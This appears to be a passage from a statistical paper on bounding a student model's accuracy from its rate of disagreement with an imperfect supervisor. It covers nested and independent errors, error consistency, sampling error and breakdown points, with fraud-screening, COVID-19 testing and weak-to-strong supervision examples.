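The previous section showed that a and d alone can never prove that a student is more accurate than a yes/no supervisor that is right more than half the time. Separate figures for the supervisor's "yes" and "no" answers can prove this if most of its answers of one kind are wrong. That can happen even with an accurate supervisor when one of the two true labels is rare.

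For example, a supervisor with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% screens 1,000 bank transactions for fraud and flags 135 of them. The formula for p gives 0.035/0.7, or 5%, so 50 of the transactions are fraudulent. The supervisor caught 40 of these and flagged 95 legitimate ones, so its accuracy is 89.5%. Suppose the student clears 100 of the 135 flagged transactions and agrees with the supervisor on everything else. At most 40 of those changes can be new errors, so at least 60 are corrections. The student's accuracy is therefore between 91.5% and 98.5%, which is higher than the supervisor's. The interval from a and d alone would be 79.5% to 99.5%.

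The proof works because the student changes more than twice as many "yes" answers as the supervisor got right. That is possible only if the supervisor's "yes" answers are mostly wrong, in which case a program that never flagged anything would also beat the supervisor. Such a program would be right on 950 of the 1,000 transactions, and the student may do worse. The student is also worse than the supervisor at catching fraud, because it leaves only 35 transactions flagged and so catches at most 70% of the fraudulent ones, while the supervisor catches 80%. Obradović proves that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable. Data from a single comparison can show that a new test has higher sensitivity than the old one, or higher specificity, but not both.

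### Splitting the items by difficulty or confidence

An audit might sort the items by something other than the supervisor's label, recording accuracy separately for easy and hard items, or for labels the supervisor gave with high and low confidence. The same method applies, which is to compute the interval within each group and then average the lower ends and the upper ends separately, weighting each group by its share of the items.

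Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard. The supervisor is right on every easy item and on 60% of the hard ones, and the student disagrees with it on 5% of the easy items and 25% of the hard ones. Overall, a is still 80% and d is still 15%.

| Items | Supervisor accuracy | Disagreement rate | Lowest student accuracy | Highest student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 100% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
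| Hard half | 60% | 25% | 35% | 85% |
| All, using the split | 80% | 15% | 65% | 90% |
| All, ignoring the split | 80% | 15% | 65% | 95% |

The student could reach the original upper end of 95% only if every disagreement corrected a supervisor mistake. The supervisor makes no mistakes on the easy half, so every disagreement there is a new error by the student, and the upper end must be below 95%. The hard half has more supervisor mistakes than disagreements, but disagreements on easy items cannot correct those extra mistakes.

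Splitting the items can never widen the range. An answer key that gives the supervisor 100% on the easy items and 60% on the hard ones also gives it 80% overall, so the split can rule out answer keys but not add any. The resulting interval is also sharp, because any answer key that fits the easy items can be combined with any that fits the hard ones. But some splits don't narrow the range. If the supervisor is right on 85% of one half and 75% of the other, and the student disagrees on 15% of each, the range is still 65% to 95%. The upper end falls only if some groups have more disagreements than supervisor mistakes and others have fewer. Researchers in causal inference use the same technique, and *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* examines when background information about the subjects tightens the bounds on a treatment's average effect.

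Splitting the data helps only if we know the supervisor's accuracy in each group. If we knew only that it was 80% overall, we could learn nothing more about the student from the different disagreement rates on easy and hard items. Even a small error in the group figures matters. If the supervisor is right on 98% of the easy items and 62% of the hard ones, the student's highest possible accuracy is 92% instead of 90%. If the figures are 95% and 65%, the maximum is 95%, the same as without the split.

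For items with three or more possible labels, splitting the data into groups cannot prove that the student is more accurate than the supervisor, because the simple interval cannot prove this within any group. For yes/no items, splitting can prove it only if the supervisor is wrong more often than right in at least one group.

Sorting by confidence suits AI supervisors because many models can attach a probability to each label. An audit might find that the supervisor is right on 99% of the labels to which it gives a probability above 0.95. If the student disputes more than 1% of those labels, some of the disagreements must be new errors.

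The ideal split would separate the disputed items from the undisputed ones. If a yes/no supervisor were right on 40% of the disputed items, the student would be right on the other 60%, and its accuracy would be 0.80 + 0.15 × (2 × 0.6 − 1) = 83%. The supervisor's average confidence on the disputed items is not a reliable estimate of its accuracy on them, because a supervisor that is right on 90% of the labels it is 90% sure of could be right on far fewer of those the student disputes, especially if the student knows things that the supervisor doesn't.

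### When the supervisor's accuracy is uncertain

All of these calculations rely on audit figures that may be out of date or come from somewhat different items. Sensitivity and specificity have an advantage over a single accuracy figure when the share of fraud changes, because the formula for p calculates the new share from the number of flagged transactions. If half of the transactions in an earlier audit had been fraudulent, the fraud supervisor's accuracy in that audit would have been 85%. On the new transactions, where only 5% are fraudulent, it is 89.5%.

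The share of items to which the supervisor says "yes" also provides a partial check on the audit figures. A supervisor with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% should say "yes" to between 10% and 80% of items, whatever the proportion whose correct answer is "yes". If it says "yes" to only 5% of a large collection, at least one of the two figures is wrong for that collection.

But sensitivity and specificity can also change, for example with how ill the patients are. When a language model judges other models' answers, its sensitivity and specificity may depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one calibration for several models without justification. It also warns that even a modest remaining bias can lead to a false claim about which of two nearly tied models is better.

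If the supervisor's accuracy, a, is known only to within a range, combining the student's intervals for every value in that range gives a sharp result, as Obradović proves, as long as each interval is sharp. Checking only the two ends of the range can miss the student's highest possible accuracy. Suppose the disagreement rate, d, is 15% and a is between 80% and 90%. The student's accuracy can be at most 95% if a is either 80% or 90%. But if a is 85%, the supervisor's error rate equals the disagreement rate, and the student could be perfect. The combined interval is therefore 65% to 100%.

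Obradović's application to the rapid COVID-19 test shows how much the assumed accuracy of PCR can matter. The false negative rate of 20% to 23.9% given earlier assumes that PCR catches 90% of infections. The 117 infections PCR found in the study then imply 130 in all, of which the rapid test detected between 99 and 104. If PCR catches anywhere from 80% to 90%, his range widens to 20% to 32.3%, which still excludes the apparent rate of 15.4%. He also assumes that the rapid test tends to miss the infections that PCR misses, but this doesn't affect the bounds in this study.

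### Adding sampling error

The analysis so far treats a and d as exact, but in practice both are estimated from samples. More unlabeled items can make the estimate of d as precise as desired, but estimating a requires audited items, which are expensive.

As long as d is smaller than both a and 1 − a, the interval runs from a − d to a + d. Sampling error in a then shifts the whole interval up or down, while sampling error in d widens or narrows it.

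Suppose an audit of 400 items puts a at 80%, and there are enough unlabeled items to estimate d at 15% with almost no sampling error. The standard error of a, which measures its typical sampling error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or two percentage points. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures its target in 95% of repeated samples, and that target could be the whole identified interval or just the student's accuracy, s.

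The audit figure may be too high, which could cut off the lower end of the interval, or too low, which could cut off the upper end. To capture the whole interval, we add the usual allowance of 1.96 standard errors on each side, which gives a confidence interval of 61.1% to 98.9%.

A confidence interval that only has to cover s can be narrower than one that has to cover the whole range of possible values. Imbens and Manski (2004) point out in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that the true value can be close to at most one end of a wide interval. If s is near the lower end, only an audit figure that is too high can cause a miss. The full 5% risk can therefore go to errors in one direction, which requires an allowance of only 1.645 standard errors on each side. The resulting interval for s, 61.7% to 98.3%, is the relevant one for deciding whether the student is better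 than the supervisor. It is only slightly narrower, because most of the width comes from not knowing which disagreements are corrections, and even an infinitely large audit would leave a range of 30 points.

The smaller allowance fails when the student hardly ever disagrees. The identified interval is then so narrow that s is close to both ends, and a supposed 95% confidence interval may capture it only about 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski correct for this with an allowance of C standard errors, where C solves

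Φ(C + w/σ) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

Here w is the estimated width of the identified interval, σ is the standard error of its ends, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. C is 1.645 when w is large and rises to 1.96 as w shrinks to zero. In the example, a disagreement rate of 1% would make w equal to σ and C about 1.68.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, shows that the general version of this method implicitly relies on an unusually precise estimate of w. This is a minor concern here because w is twice the disagreement rate, which can be estimated precisely from plentiful unlabeled items. If further assumptions make the interval very narrow, however, sampling error may put the estimated lower end above the upper one, leaving no interval. Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially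 Identified Parameters*, offers a method that avoids this.

If both a and d have noticeable sampling error, a simple but cautious approach is to find a confidence interval for each and keep every student accuracy that fits some pair of values from the two intervals. Obradović describes a correction for combining two independent samples this way. For 95% confidence overall, each interval needs a confidence level of about 97.5%. With 400 audited items and 2,000 unlabeled ones, the interval for a is 75.5% to 84.5%, and the interval for d is 13.2% to 16.8%. The student's accuracy could then be from about 59% to 100%.

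Splitting the items increases sampling error, because each group contains only some of the audited items. If 200 of the 400 audited items are easy and the supervisor gets all of them right, its true accuracy on easy items could be as low as about 98.5%. Assuming its overall accuracy is exactly 80%, this uncertainty raises the student's highest possible accuracy from 90% to 91.5%.

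## What follows if the student errs only where the supervisor errs?

Whether the student is better than its supervisor depends on how many of their disagreements are new errors. The simplest assumption is nested errors, meaning that the student errs only where the supervisor errs, so e = 0. The student then keeps every correct answer the supervisor gives.

On yes/no items, every disagreement is then a correction. The identity d = c + e becomes d = c, and s = a + c − e becomes

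s = a + d

If the supervisor is right on 80% of items and the student disagrees on 15%, then under this assumption the student is right on exactly 95%. Without it, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 95%, so the assumption gives the highest possible value.

If the student errs only where the supervisor errs, it must be at least as accurate as the supervisor, whatever the disagreement rate. The assumption therefore already contains much of the conclusion, and the disagreement rate is needed only to work out the size of the gain. Anyone who doubts that the student is at least as accurate should also doubt the assumption.

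Causal inference has a similar assumption, called monotonicity. For a disease and a risk factor, it means that exposure never prevents the disease in anyone. Suppose 30% of people fall ill if exposed and 10% if not. If exposure protects nobody, it makes exactly 20% of people ill who would otherwise have stayed healthy, even though nobody can observe the same person both exposed and unexposed. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that without monotonicity this estimate is still a lower bound. In the example, the share would be between 20% and 30%. Without the assumption of nested errors, a + d is instead an upper bound on the student's accuracy, because any errors the student makes where the supervisor is right reduce that accuracy.

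### Three or more labels

With more than two labels, some disagreements may be differing errors. If e = 0, then d = c + m and s = a + c. Corrections can make up anything from none to all of the disagreements, so

a ≤ s ≤ a + d

A student that disagrees with an 80%-accurate supervisor on 15% of chess puzzles is therefore between 80% and 95% accurate. Any value in that range is possible, because the best move on each disputed puzzle could be either the student's or a third move.

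If the errors are nested, the student is still no worse than the supervisor, but it is no longer guaranteed to be better. It might have replaced 15 bad moves with 15 other bad moves. The assumption allows this, although it would be strange over thousands of puzzles, since a single correction would put the student ahead.

### Data that contradict nested errors

If the student makes no new errors, it disagrees only on items that the supervisor gets wrong. The disagreement rate therefore cannot exceed the supervisor's error rate:

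d ≤ 1 − a

Suppose the supervisor is 80% accurate and the student disagrees with it on 25% of items. Out of every 100 items, at most 20 of the 25 disagreements can fall on supervisor mistakes, so the student must err on at least five items the supervisor got right. This shows, without an answer key, that the student doesn't err only where the supervisor errs, however many labels there are. The student could still be more accurate than the supervisor, with an accuracy of up to 95%.

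If an audit gives the supervisor's accuracy for separate groups of items, the condition must hold within each group. In the earlier example with easy and hard items, the supervisor got every easy item right and the student disagreed on 5% of them, so the student made new errors there, even though the overall figures are consistent with nested errors. In the fraud example, the supervisor wrongly flagged 95 transactions and the student cleared 100 of the flagged ones, so the student cleared at least five fraudulent transactions. It was still more accurate than the supervisor.

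The assumption can be false even when d is no larger than 1 − a. The 89% student and the 71% student from the opening example both meet this condition, yet each makes new errors. When the condition holds, every disagreement could be a correction, so a and d alone cannot reveal new errors.

The same thing happens with real models. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) study what happens when developers replace an old image classifier with a new one. They call new errors "negative flips" and corrections "positive flips". They compared two networks that differed only in the random values from which training started. Each was right on 78.3% of images, and they disagreed on 10.4%, well below the 21.7% that each got wrong. If we treated one network as the supervisor and assumed nested errors, we would conclude that the other made no new errors and had an accuracy between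 78.3% and 88.7%. Yan and colleagues estimate that about half of the disagreements were new errors, assuming an equal split between negative and positive flips.

Someone with very strong reasons to believe in nested errors could instead use the condition to check the audit. If the student makes no new errors and disagrees with the supervisor on 25% of items, the supervisor can be right on at most 75% of all items. An audit figure of 80% would then be out of date or come from easier items. Tian and Pearl suggest a similar use of monotonicity. If that assumption is beyond doubt, data that violate its implications suggest that two sets of subjects came from different populations.

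### The opposite assumption

We could equally assume that the supervisor errs only where the student errs. There are then no corrections, so c = 0, and on yes/no items every disagreement is a new error:

s = a − d

The same 80% supervisor accuracy and 15% disagreement rate now give a student accuracy of 65% instead of 95%. With more than two possible labels, the student's accuracy would be between 65% and 80%, so it would be no better than its supervisor.

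This assumption might suit a small model that learns from the labels of a much larger one. Medical researchers have made a similar but weaker assumption. Obradović describes a 1981 analysis by Thibodeau which assumes that the newer test is no more accurate than the older one.

The reversed assumption is also harder to refute. On yes/no items it requires only that d be no larger than a, and a student will rarely disagree with an 80%-accurate supervisor on more than 80% of items. With that supervisor, a disagreement rate of 25% contradicts nested errors but is compatible with the reversed assumption.

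One party's errors would contain the other's if the items could be ranked by difficulty and each party got everything right up to some level and nothing beyond it. A pupil who can do long division can usually add, for example, but perfect rankings are rare even for narrow skills. With such a ranking, the student in the running example would be either 95% or 65% accurate, and we could choose 95% only if we already knew that the student was more accurate than the supervisor. If the disagreement rate were 25%, the only accuracy possible under such a ranking would be 55%, so the student would have to be less accurate than the supervisor.

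### How many new errors are too many?

A single new error makes the exact assumption false, so it is more realistic to allow new errors on at most a share ε of all items. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), earlier work on model updates uses both versions, requiring the rate of negative flips (new errors) to be either zero or no higher than a fixed constant.

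On yes/no items, c = d − e, so the student's accuracy is s = a + d − 2e. If e is at most ε, then

s ≥ a + d − 2ε

This lower limit is above a only if ε < d/2. The table applies this to an 80% accurate supervisor and a 15% disagreement rate. The student's highest possible accuracy is 95% in every row.

| Most new errors allowed (ε) | Supervisor's correct answers kept, at least | Lowest student accuracy | Proven better? |
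|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% | yes |
| 2.5% | 96.9% | 90% | yes |
| 5% | 93.8% | 85% | yes |
| 7.5% | 90.6% | 80% | no, may be equal |
| 10% | 87.5% | 75% | no |
| 15% | 81.3% | 65% | no |

To be certified as better, the student must keep more than about 90.6% of the supervisor's correct answers. The disagreement rate already guarantees 81.3%, since 15 disagreements can change at most 15 of the supervisor's 80 correct answers, so the requirement is harder to meet than it may sound. It is stricter for a student that changes fewer answers. With a disagreement rate of 5%, the student would have to keep more than 96.9%.

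Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, recommend starting with a conclusion and looking for the weakest assumption that would support it, given the data. The point at which the assumption becomes too weak to support the conclusion is called a breakdown point. For the conclusion that the student is more accurate than the supervisor, the breakdown point is a new-error rate of d/2, which we can measure on unlabeled items without knowing the supervisor's accuracy. A stronger conclusion leaves less room for new errors. To conclude that the student is at least 90% accurate in the running example, we would have to know that new errors make up at most 2.5% of items. No limit on new errors could show that it is 97% accurate, because even exact nesting gives only 95%.

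Data that refute the exact assumption can still be consistent with the relaxed one. With a 25% disagreement rate and a supervisor that is 80% accurate, at least 5% of items are new errors, but the student is still more accurate than the supervisor if new errors stay below 12.5%. If we knew that new errors made up at most 8% of items, the student's accuracy would be between 89% and 95%. Above a 40% disagreement rate, the student must be less accurate than the supervisor, so no limit on new errors that fits the data can be used to show that the student is better.

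On chess puzzles, a limit on new errors is not enough. All the other disagreements could be differing errors, so the student's accuracy could be as low as a − ε. We also need a limit on differing errors, which we can call μ. Since s = a + d − m − 2e, the student is certainly better if

2ε + μ < d

Masten and Poirier call the boundary between combinations of assumptions that are enough to support a conclusion and those that are not a breakdown frontier. Here, each additional percentage point of new errors allowed lowers the limit on differing errors by two points. If the disagreement rate is 15% and differing errors make up at most 5% of items, new errors must stay below 5%.

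### Why a student might keep everything its supervisor knows

The case for nested errors rests on what the student learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues argue that a strong pretrained model should already have good internal representations of the tasks that matter for alignment. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether that code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels then only have to elicit knowledge the student already has.

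This argument supports nested errors only if the student can correctly answer every item the supervisor gets right. Even if training brings out the student's best answer on every item, some of those answers may be wrong where the supervisor is right.

The extra premise is most plausible when the two models were built and trained in similar ways. The models that Burns and colleagues used shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, so the smaller supervisors had no pretraining data that the larger students lacked. The supervisors did have one advantage, because they were trained on true labels for the task.

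### Why it might lose some correct answers

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether a stronger model knows everything a weaker one does. They fine-tuned strong models on true labels, to bring out as much of their knowledge as possible, and compared them with weaker supervisors on 15 language tasks. The supervisors were still right on some items that the strong models got wrong, about 3% of the total judging by the paper's average figures. When the strong models were trained on the supervisors' labels instead, they got 42% of these items right, apparently because they had picked up some of the supervisors' extra knowledge. On the other 58%, they made errors the supervisors had not made.

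Human supervisors might have more knowledge of this kind than a small language model. For example, a programmer's colleague may know the intended meaning of an ambiguous request because of a conversation that no model has seen.

Differences in training also change which items a model gets wrong. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) considers developers who collect more data and fine-tune the original pretrained model again on the old and new data together. The new model is better but has a high rate of negative flips (items the old model got right and the new one gets wrong), even though it has trained on everything the old one saw. A change of architecture can have the same effect without any new data. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes that the new network may make fewer errors overall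 but make them on different items.

Some new errors are due to chance. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Changing only the random seed for fine-tuning altered about 8% of the predictions but changed overall accuracy by just 0.1 percentage points. A student whose answers are this unstable will, by chance, get some questions wrong that its supervisor got right, even if it has all the relevant knowledge.

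Zhong and colleagues trained 50 copies of each model size to separate luck from lasting differences, and recorded how often each size got each item right. The largest size was 10 points more accurate overall than the smallest, but it was less often right on at least 4% of items. Some of those items had wrong or debatable answer keys, so the larger models may not have been at fault there, but other items had correct keys.

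These findings make exact nesting hard to believe, so a + d is probably too high. If 3% of items in the running example were new errors, the student's accuracy would be 89% instead of 95%. The relaxed assumption is more plausible, since a model can lose a few of its predecessor's correct answers and still gain many more. Whether new errors make up less than half of the disagreements has to be measured in each case.

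### Copying satisfies the assumption

The easiest way to avoid new errors is to copy the supervisor. A perfect copy makes exactly the supervisor's errors, so e = 0 and d = 0, and it gains no accuracy (s = a). Yan and colleagues make the same point about updates, noting that a developer can eliminate negative flips by keeping the old model.

Lang and colleagues describe how training can produce such a copy. In their example, the supervisor uses two rules, labeling a document positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can match these labels perfectly by giving weight to just those two words, and it then repeats every mistake the rules make. However, a student built on a pretrained language model improved on the same rules.

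Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, a student trained simply to match its supervisor's labels would imitate the supervisor perfectly. They also warn that future models will probably know in detail how people behave, which could make human supervisors easier to imitate than the small supervisor models in their experiments. Such a student might make very few new errors, but d/2, the limit those errors must stay under, would also be close to zero.

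A useful student would copy the supervisor only where the supervisor is right. Yan and colleagues tried to train image classifiers this way, by penalising departures from the old model more heavily on training images that the old model had classified correctly. When they retrained the same kind of network, this reduced negative flips from 6.4% of images to 2.4%, although the new network was no more accurate than the old one. The method needs true labels for the training images, because a developer who has only the supervisor's labels cannot tell which of them the student should copy.

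## What follows from assumptions about how the two sets of errors are related?

Nested errors are an extreme case. Other assumptions concern only how often the student and the supervisor are wrong on the same items. For yes/no items, that rate is the only number needed besides a and d to calculate the student's accuracy, because s = 2 − a − d − 2 P(both wrong). Any limit on the share of items that both get wrong therefore also limits the student's accuracy.

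### Independent errors

The two sets of errors are independent if the student is just as likely to be right where the supervisor is wrong as where it is right. New errors then make up a share a(1 − s) of all items and corrections a share (1 − a)s, so

d = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s = a − (2a − 1)s

and therefore

s = (a − d) / (2a − 1)

With a supervisor accuracy of 80% and a disagreement rate of 25%, the student's accuracy would be 0.55/0.60, or 91.7%. Out of every 100 items, the student would correct about 18 of the supervisor's 20 mistakes and make about seven new ones.

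If the two sets of errors are independent, more disagreement means a less accurate student, whereas if they are nested, it means a more accurate one. Suppose the errors are independent and the supervisor is right 80% of the time. A perfect student then disagrees with the supervisor on 20% of items, a student that guesses at random on 50%, and one that is always wrong on 80%. Each extra point of disagreement implies that the student's accuracy is 1.7 points lower. If the supervisor is right only 60% of the time, each extra point implies a drop of five points. If the supervisor is right half the time, every student with independent errors disagrees with it on half the items, so the disagreement rate can't be used to estimate the student's accuracy.

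If the supervisor is 80% accurate and the student's errors are independent of the supervisor's, a disagreement rate of 15% would give the student an accuracy of 108%. This is impossible, so at that rate the errors cannot be independent. Four out of five errors by an independent student fall on items the supervisor got right, where they add a disagreement, and only one in five falls on an item the supervisor got wrong, where it removes one. An independent student therefore disagrees with the supervisor at least as often as a perfect student would, so the disagreement rate d must be at least 1 − a, where a is the supervisor's accuracy. Independence also requires d to be at most a. If d is below 1 − a, the student and the supervisor must share more errors than chance would produce.

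If the two sets of errors are independent, the disagreement rate can show that the student is more accurate than its supervisor. Two independent models that both have accuracy a = 80% disagree on 2a(1 − a) = 32% of items, so a student that disagrees with an 80% accurate supervisor on between 20% and 32% of items is the more accurate of the two. This can hold even when the supervisor's accuracy is uncertain. At 25% disagreement, as the supervisor's accuracy rises from 78% to 82%, the student's falls from 94.6% to 89.1%, which is still higher than the supervisor's.

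Medical researchers usually assume that two tests' errors are independent among the sick and, separately, among the healthy. Obradović cites work going back to 1966 showing that this assumption point-identifies a new test's sensitivity and specificity if those of the old test are known. In his example, the old test is 90% accurate in both groups and the two tests disagree on 10% of patients. Independence would then imply that the new test is perfect. He considers the assumption untenable for many pairs of tests, such as two that use the same kind of sample.

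In the COVID-19 study, the rapid test detected 84.6% of the infections that PCR found. If PCR catches 90% of infections, it missed 13. With independent errors, the rapid test should have detected about 84.6% of those too, or 11. But only five patients in the whole study tested positive on the rapid test and negative on PCR, so independence is hard to reconcile with PCR catching 90% of infections.

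Independence is popular in machine learning because it makes it possible to estimate accuracies without any labels. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, give methods for yes/no classifiers and prove that, under standard independence assumptions, the estimates converge on the true accuracies. One can see why this is possible by rewriting the formula for d as

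1 − 2d = (2a − 1)(2s − 1)

Three classifiers form three pairs, which give three such equations for the three unknown accuracies, so a does not have to be known in advance. If each classifier is more accurate than a coin flip, the equations have only one solution.

Researchers sometimes assume that errors are independent for convenience. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) combines 13 classifiers of brain signals. Allowing for every way their errors could overlap would have meant estimating 8,191 error rates, so the paper assumes independence and estimates 13. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) objects to an earlier method of this kind, arguing that the correlation between two classifiers' errors is a separate unknown that cannot be calculated from agreement rates.

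A test for independence is possible with four classifiers. Each group of three gives its own estimates, which should match if the errors are independent. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes using a mismatch as a sign of correlated errors, but leaves open how the size of the mismatch relates to the size of the correlation. A single student and its supervisor are too few for this test, so the only check available is whether d lies between 1 − a and a.

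### Errors that tend to coincide

Items differ in difficulty, and this alone makes errors coincide. Suppose half the items are easy and both parties get all of those right. On the hard half, the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student 80%, and their errors there are independent. Both are then wrong on 4% of all items, twice the 2% expected from their overall accuracies of 80% and 90%. They disagree on 22% of items, and the independence formula would convert that rate into a student accuracy of 96.7% instead of 90%. Applying the formula to the hard items alone gives the correct 80%, but this requires an audit that separated hard items from easy ones.

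A weaker assumption than independence is positive dependence, meaning that both are wrong at least as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The disagreement rate is then at most a − (2a − 1)s, and if the supervisor is right more than half the time, rearranging gives

s ≤ (a − d) / (2a − 1)

So the student's accuracy can be no higher than it would be if the errors were independent. If d is 25%, the student's accuracy is between 55% and 91.7%, instead of 55% and 95%. If d is 15%, the range stays at 65% to 95%. The assumption doesn't narrow it because the errors must coincide more often than chance whenever the disagreement rate is below 1 − a.

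Assuming that the two sets of errors are positively dependent never raises the lower end of the range for the student's accuracy, because the worst possible student, which repeats all of the supervisor's mistakes and adds its own, already satisfies the assumption. The assumption therefore cannot show that the student is better than the supervisor. It does make it easier to show that the student is worse, because the upper limit falls below the supervisor's accuracy a once the disagreement rate d exceeds 2a(1 − a). For a supervisor with 80% accuracy, that threshold is 32%, compared with 40% without the assumption.

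Observed data will rarely contradict positive dependence, because that would require a disagreement rate above a. Positive dependence seems a safe assumption for two models that find the same items hard. Obradović reports a similar judgment from Thibodeau, who wrote in 1981 that medical tests are not generally expected to be negatively dependent. But the assumption helps only someone who doubts the student's accuracy.

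Dependence between the errors also affects whether the agreement score understates or overstates the student's accuracy. If errors are independent and the student is right more than half the time, its agreement with the supervisor is lower than its accuracy. The student with 91.7% accuracy agrees with its supervisor on only 75% of items. If the errors coincide often enough, agreement is higher than accuracy. Obradović credits this observation to a 1987 paper by Deneef on rapid tests for strep throat.

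### A known degree of overlap

Positive dependence puts no upper limit on how much the errors overlap. If we knew how much they overlap, we could calculate s exactly. A common measure of overlap comes from *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which examined whether image classifiers and people fail on the same pictures. Two accurate observers will usually both be right even if their errors are unrelated, so the measure has to discount the overlap expected from their accuracies alone.

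Geirhos and colleagues first take the observed overlap, which is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. They then calculate the overlap expected from independent observers with the same accuracies, which in the notation used here is as + (1 − a)(1 − s). Error consistency, written κ, is

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

A κ of 1 means the two are always right or wrong together. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap as much as they would by chance, and a negative κ means they overlap less.

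On yes/no items, the observed overlap is 1 − d. One minus the expected overlap is a − (2a − 1)s, the disagreement rate of independent observers. Substituting these into the definition gives d = (1 − κ)(a − (2a − 1)s), and hence

s = (a − d/(1 − κ)) / (2a − 1)

The independence formula is the special case κ = 0. For other values of κ, we divide the disagreement rate by 1 − κ to get the rate we would expect if the errors were independent, then apply the same formula.

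With an 80% supervisor and a 15% disagreement rate, the student's accuracy depends on κ as follows.

| Error consistency (κ) | Student accuracy | Compared with supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 91.7% | better |
| 0.50 | 83.3% | better |
| 0.53 | 80% | equal |
| 0.60 | 70.8% | worse |

The student is more accurate than the supervisor when κ is below 1 − d/(2a(1 − a)), which is about 0.53 here. Near that value, an error of 0.01 in κ changes the estimate of the student's accuracy by more than a percentage point. If we knew only that κ was between 0.45 and 0.60, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 87.9% down to 70.8%, and we could not tell whether the student was better than the supervisor.

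The two known numbers restrict κ to between 0.35, which corresponds to the highest possible student accuracy (95%), and 0.63, which corresponds to the lowest (65%). If the student disagreed on only 5% of items, κ would have to be between 0.83 and 0.86, and the student would be better than the supervisor only if κ was below about 0.84. We therefore have to know κ more exactly when the student disagrees less.

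The 95% student has the lowest possible κ, yet the supervisor also makes every one of its errors. Its κ is low because it avoids most of the supervisor's mistakes. Two observers can reach a κ of 1 only if they are equally accurate, and Geirhos and colleagues derive limits on κ for this reason. A κ of 0.35 therefore doesn't mean that the student repeats 35% of the supervisor's errors.

Calculating κ requires true labels, so for unscored items it must be borrowed from elsewhere, such as from similar models on a task with an answer key. This is risky because even if the new pair of models had the same tendency to repeat each other's errors, a different gap in accuracy would give them a different κ.

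Goel and colleagues point out another problem, which arises with three or more labels. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as overlap, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a κ of 1. Their measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that models attach to their answers. It reduces to κ for yes/no items without probabilities. To use the formula above for chess puzzles, we would have to subtract the rate of differing errors from d, and that rate is also unknown.

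### Repeating or correcting most of the supervisor's errors

It may be easier to judge whether the student repeats most of the supervisor's errors than to estimate κ. Obradović calls one such assumption a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the old test misdiagnoses a patient of a given kind, sick or healthy, the new test is at least as likely to repeat the mistake as to avoid it.

He developed it from an informal discussion by the pathologist Paul Valenstein, who described errors as highly correlated but never defined the term. In Valenstein's numerical example, the new test repeated all of the old test's errors.

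The assumption is plausible when both tests depend on the same thing. A PCR test detects almost any virus on the swab, so when it misses an infection, the swab probably touched a place with no virus. A rapid test that uses a swab from the same place will probably miss the infection too. Obradović gives similar examples from the literature, including two skin tests for tuberculosis that rely on the same immune reaction.

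Applied to all items together, the assumption is that the student repeats at least half of the supervisor's errors. Corrections are then at most (1 − a)/2, and since s = a − d + 2c on yes/no items,

s ≤ 1 − d

The student is therefore no more accurate than its agreement score. This limit lowers the upper end of the range only if d is above (1 − a)/2, which is 10% for an 80% supervisor. Below that rate, there are too few disagreements for the student to correct half of the supervisor's mistakes, so the assumption always holds.

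If d is 15%, the student's accuracy is now between 65% and 85%, so it could still be better than the supervisor. If d is 25%, its accuracy is between 55% and 75%, so it must be worse. In general, under this assumption the student must be worse whenever d exceeds the supervisor's error rate. The assumption can never show that the student is better, because it leaves the lower end of the range unchanged. Only a disagreement rate above (1 + a)/2, or 90% here, would contradict the assumption.

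Assuming that the new test tends to repeat the old one's mistakes gives a weaker result if the assumption covers only sick patients or only healthy ones. In Obradović's example, the upper end of the range for both sensitivity and specificity falls from 100% to 95% if the assumption covers only sick patients, and to 90% if it covers both groups.

The assumption does narrow the range in another COVID-19 data set he examined, which covers 877 people without symptoms. PCR found 48 infections, which implies about 53 in all if it catches 90%. The rapid test detected 33 of the 48 and was also positive for five people who tested negative on PCR. If all five were infected, the rapid test's sensitivity would be about 71%. But PCR missed only about 5.3 infections, and under the assumption the rapid test caught at most half of them, so its maximum sensitivity falls to 66.9%.

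The assumption by Xu and colleagues that came up earlier is roughly the opposite: where the reference is wrong, the model gives no wrong label more often than the true one. On yes/no items, the student then corrects at least half of the supervisor's errors, so c is at least (1 − a)/2 and

s ≥ 1 − d

Under this assumption, the student is at least as accurate as its agreement score, so it is more accurate than the supervisor whenever d is below 1 − a. The assumption also requires d to be at least (1 − a)/2. With an 80% supervisor, for example, the student must correct at least ten mistakes per 100 items, so it must disagree on at least ten. A disagreement rate below 10% therefore contradicts the assumption, while a rate between 10% and 20%, such as 15%, means the student is better. If d is 25%, the student's accuracy is between 75% and 95%, so it could be better or worse than the supervisor.

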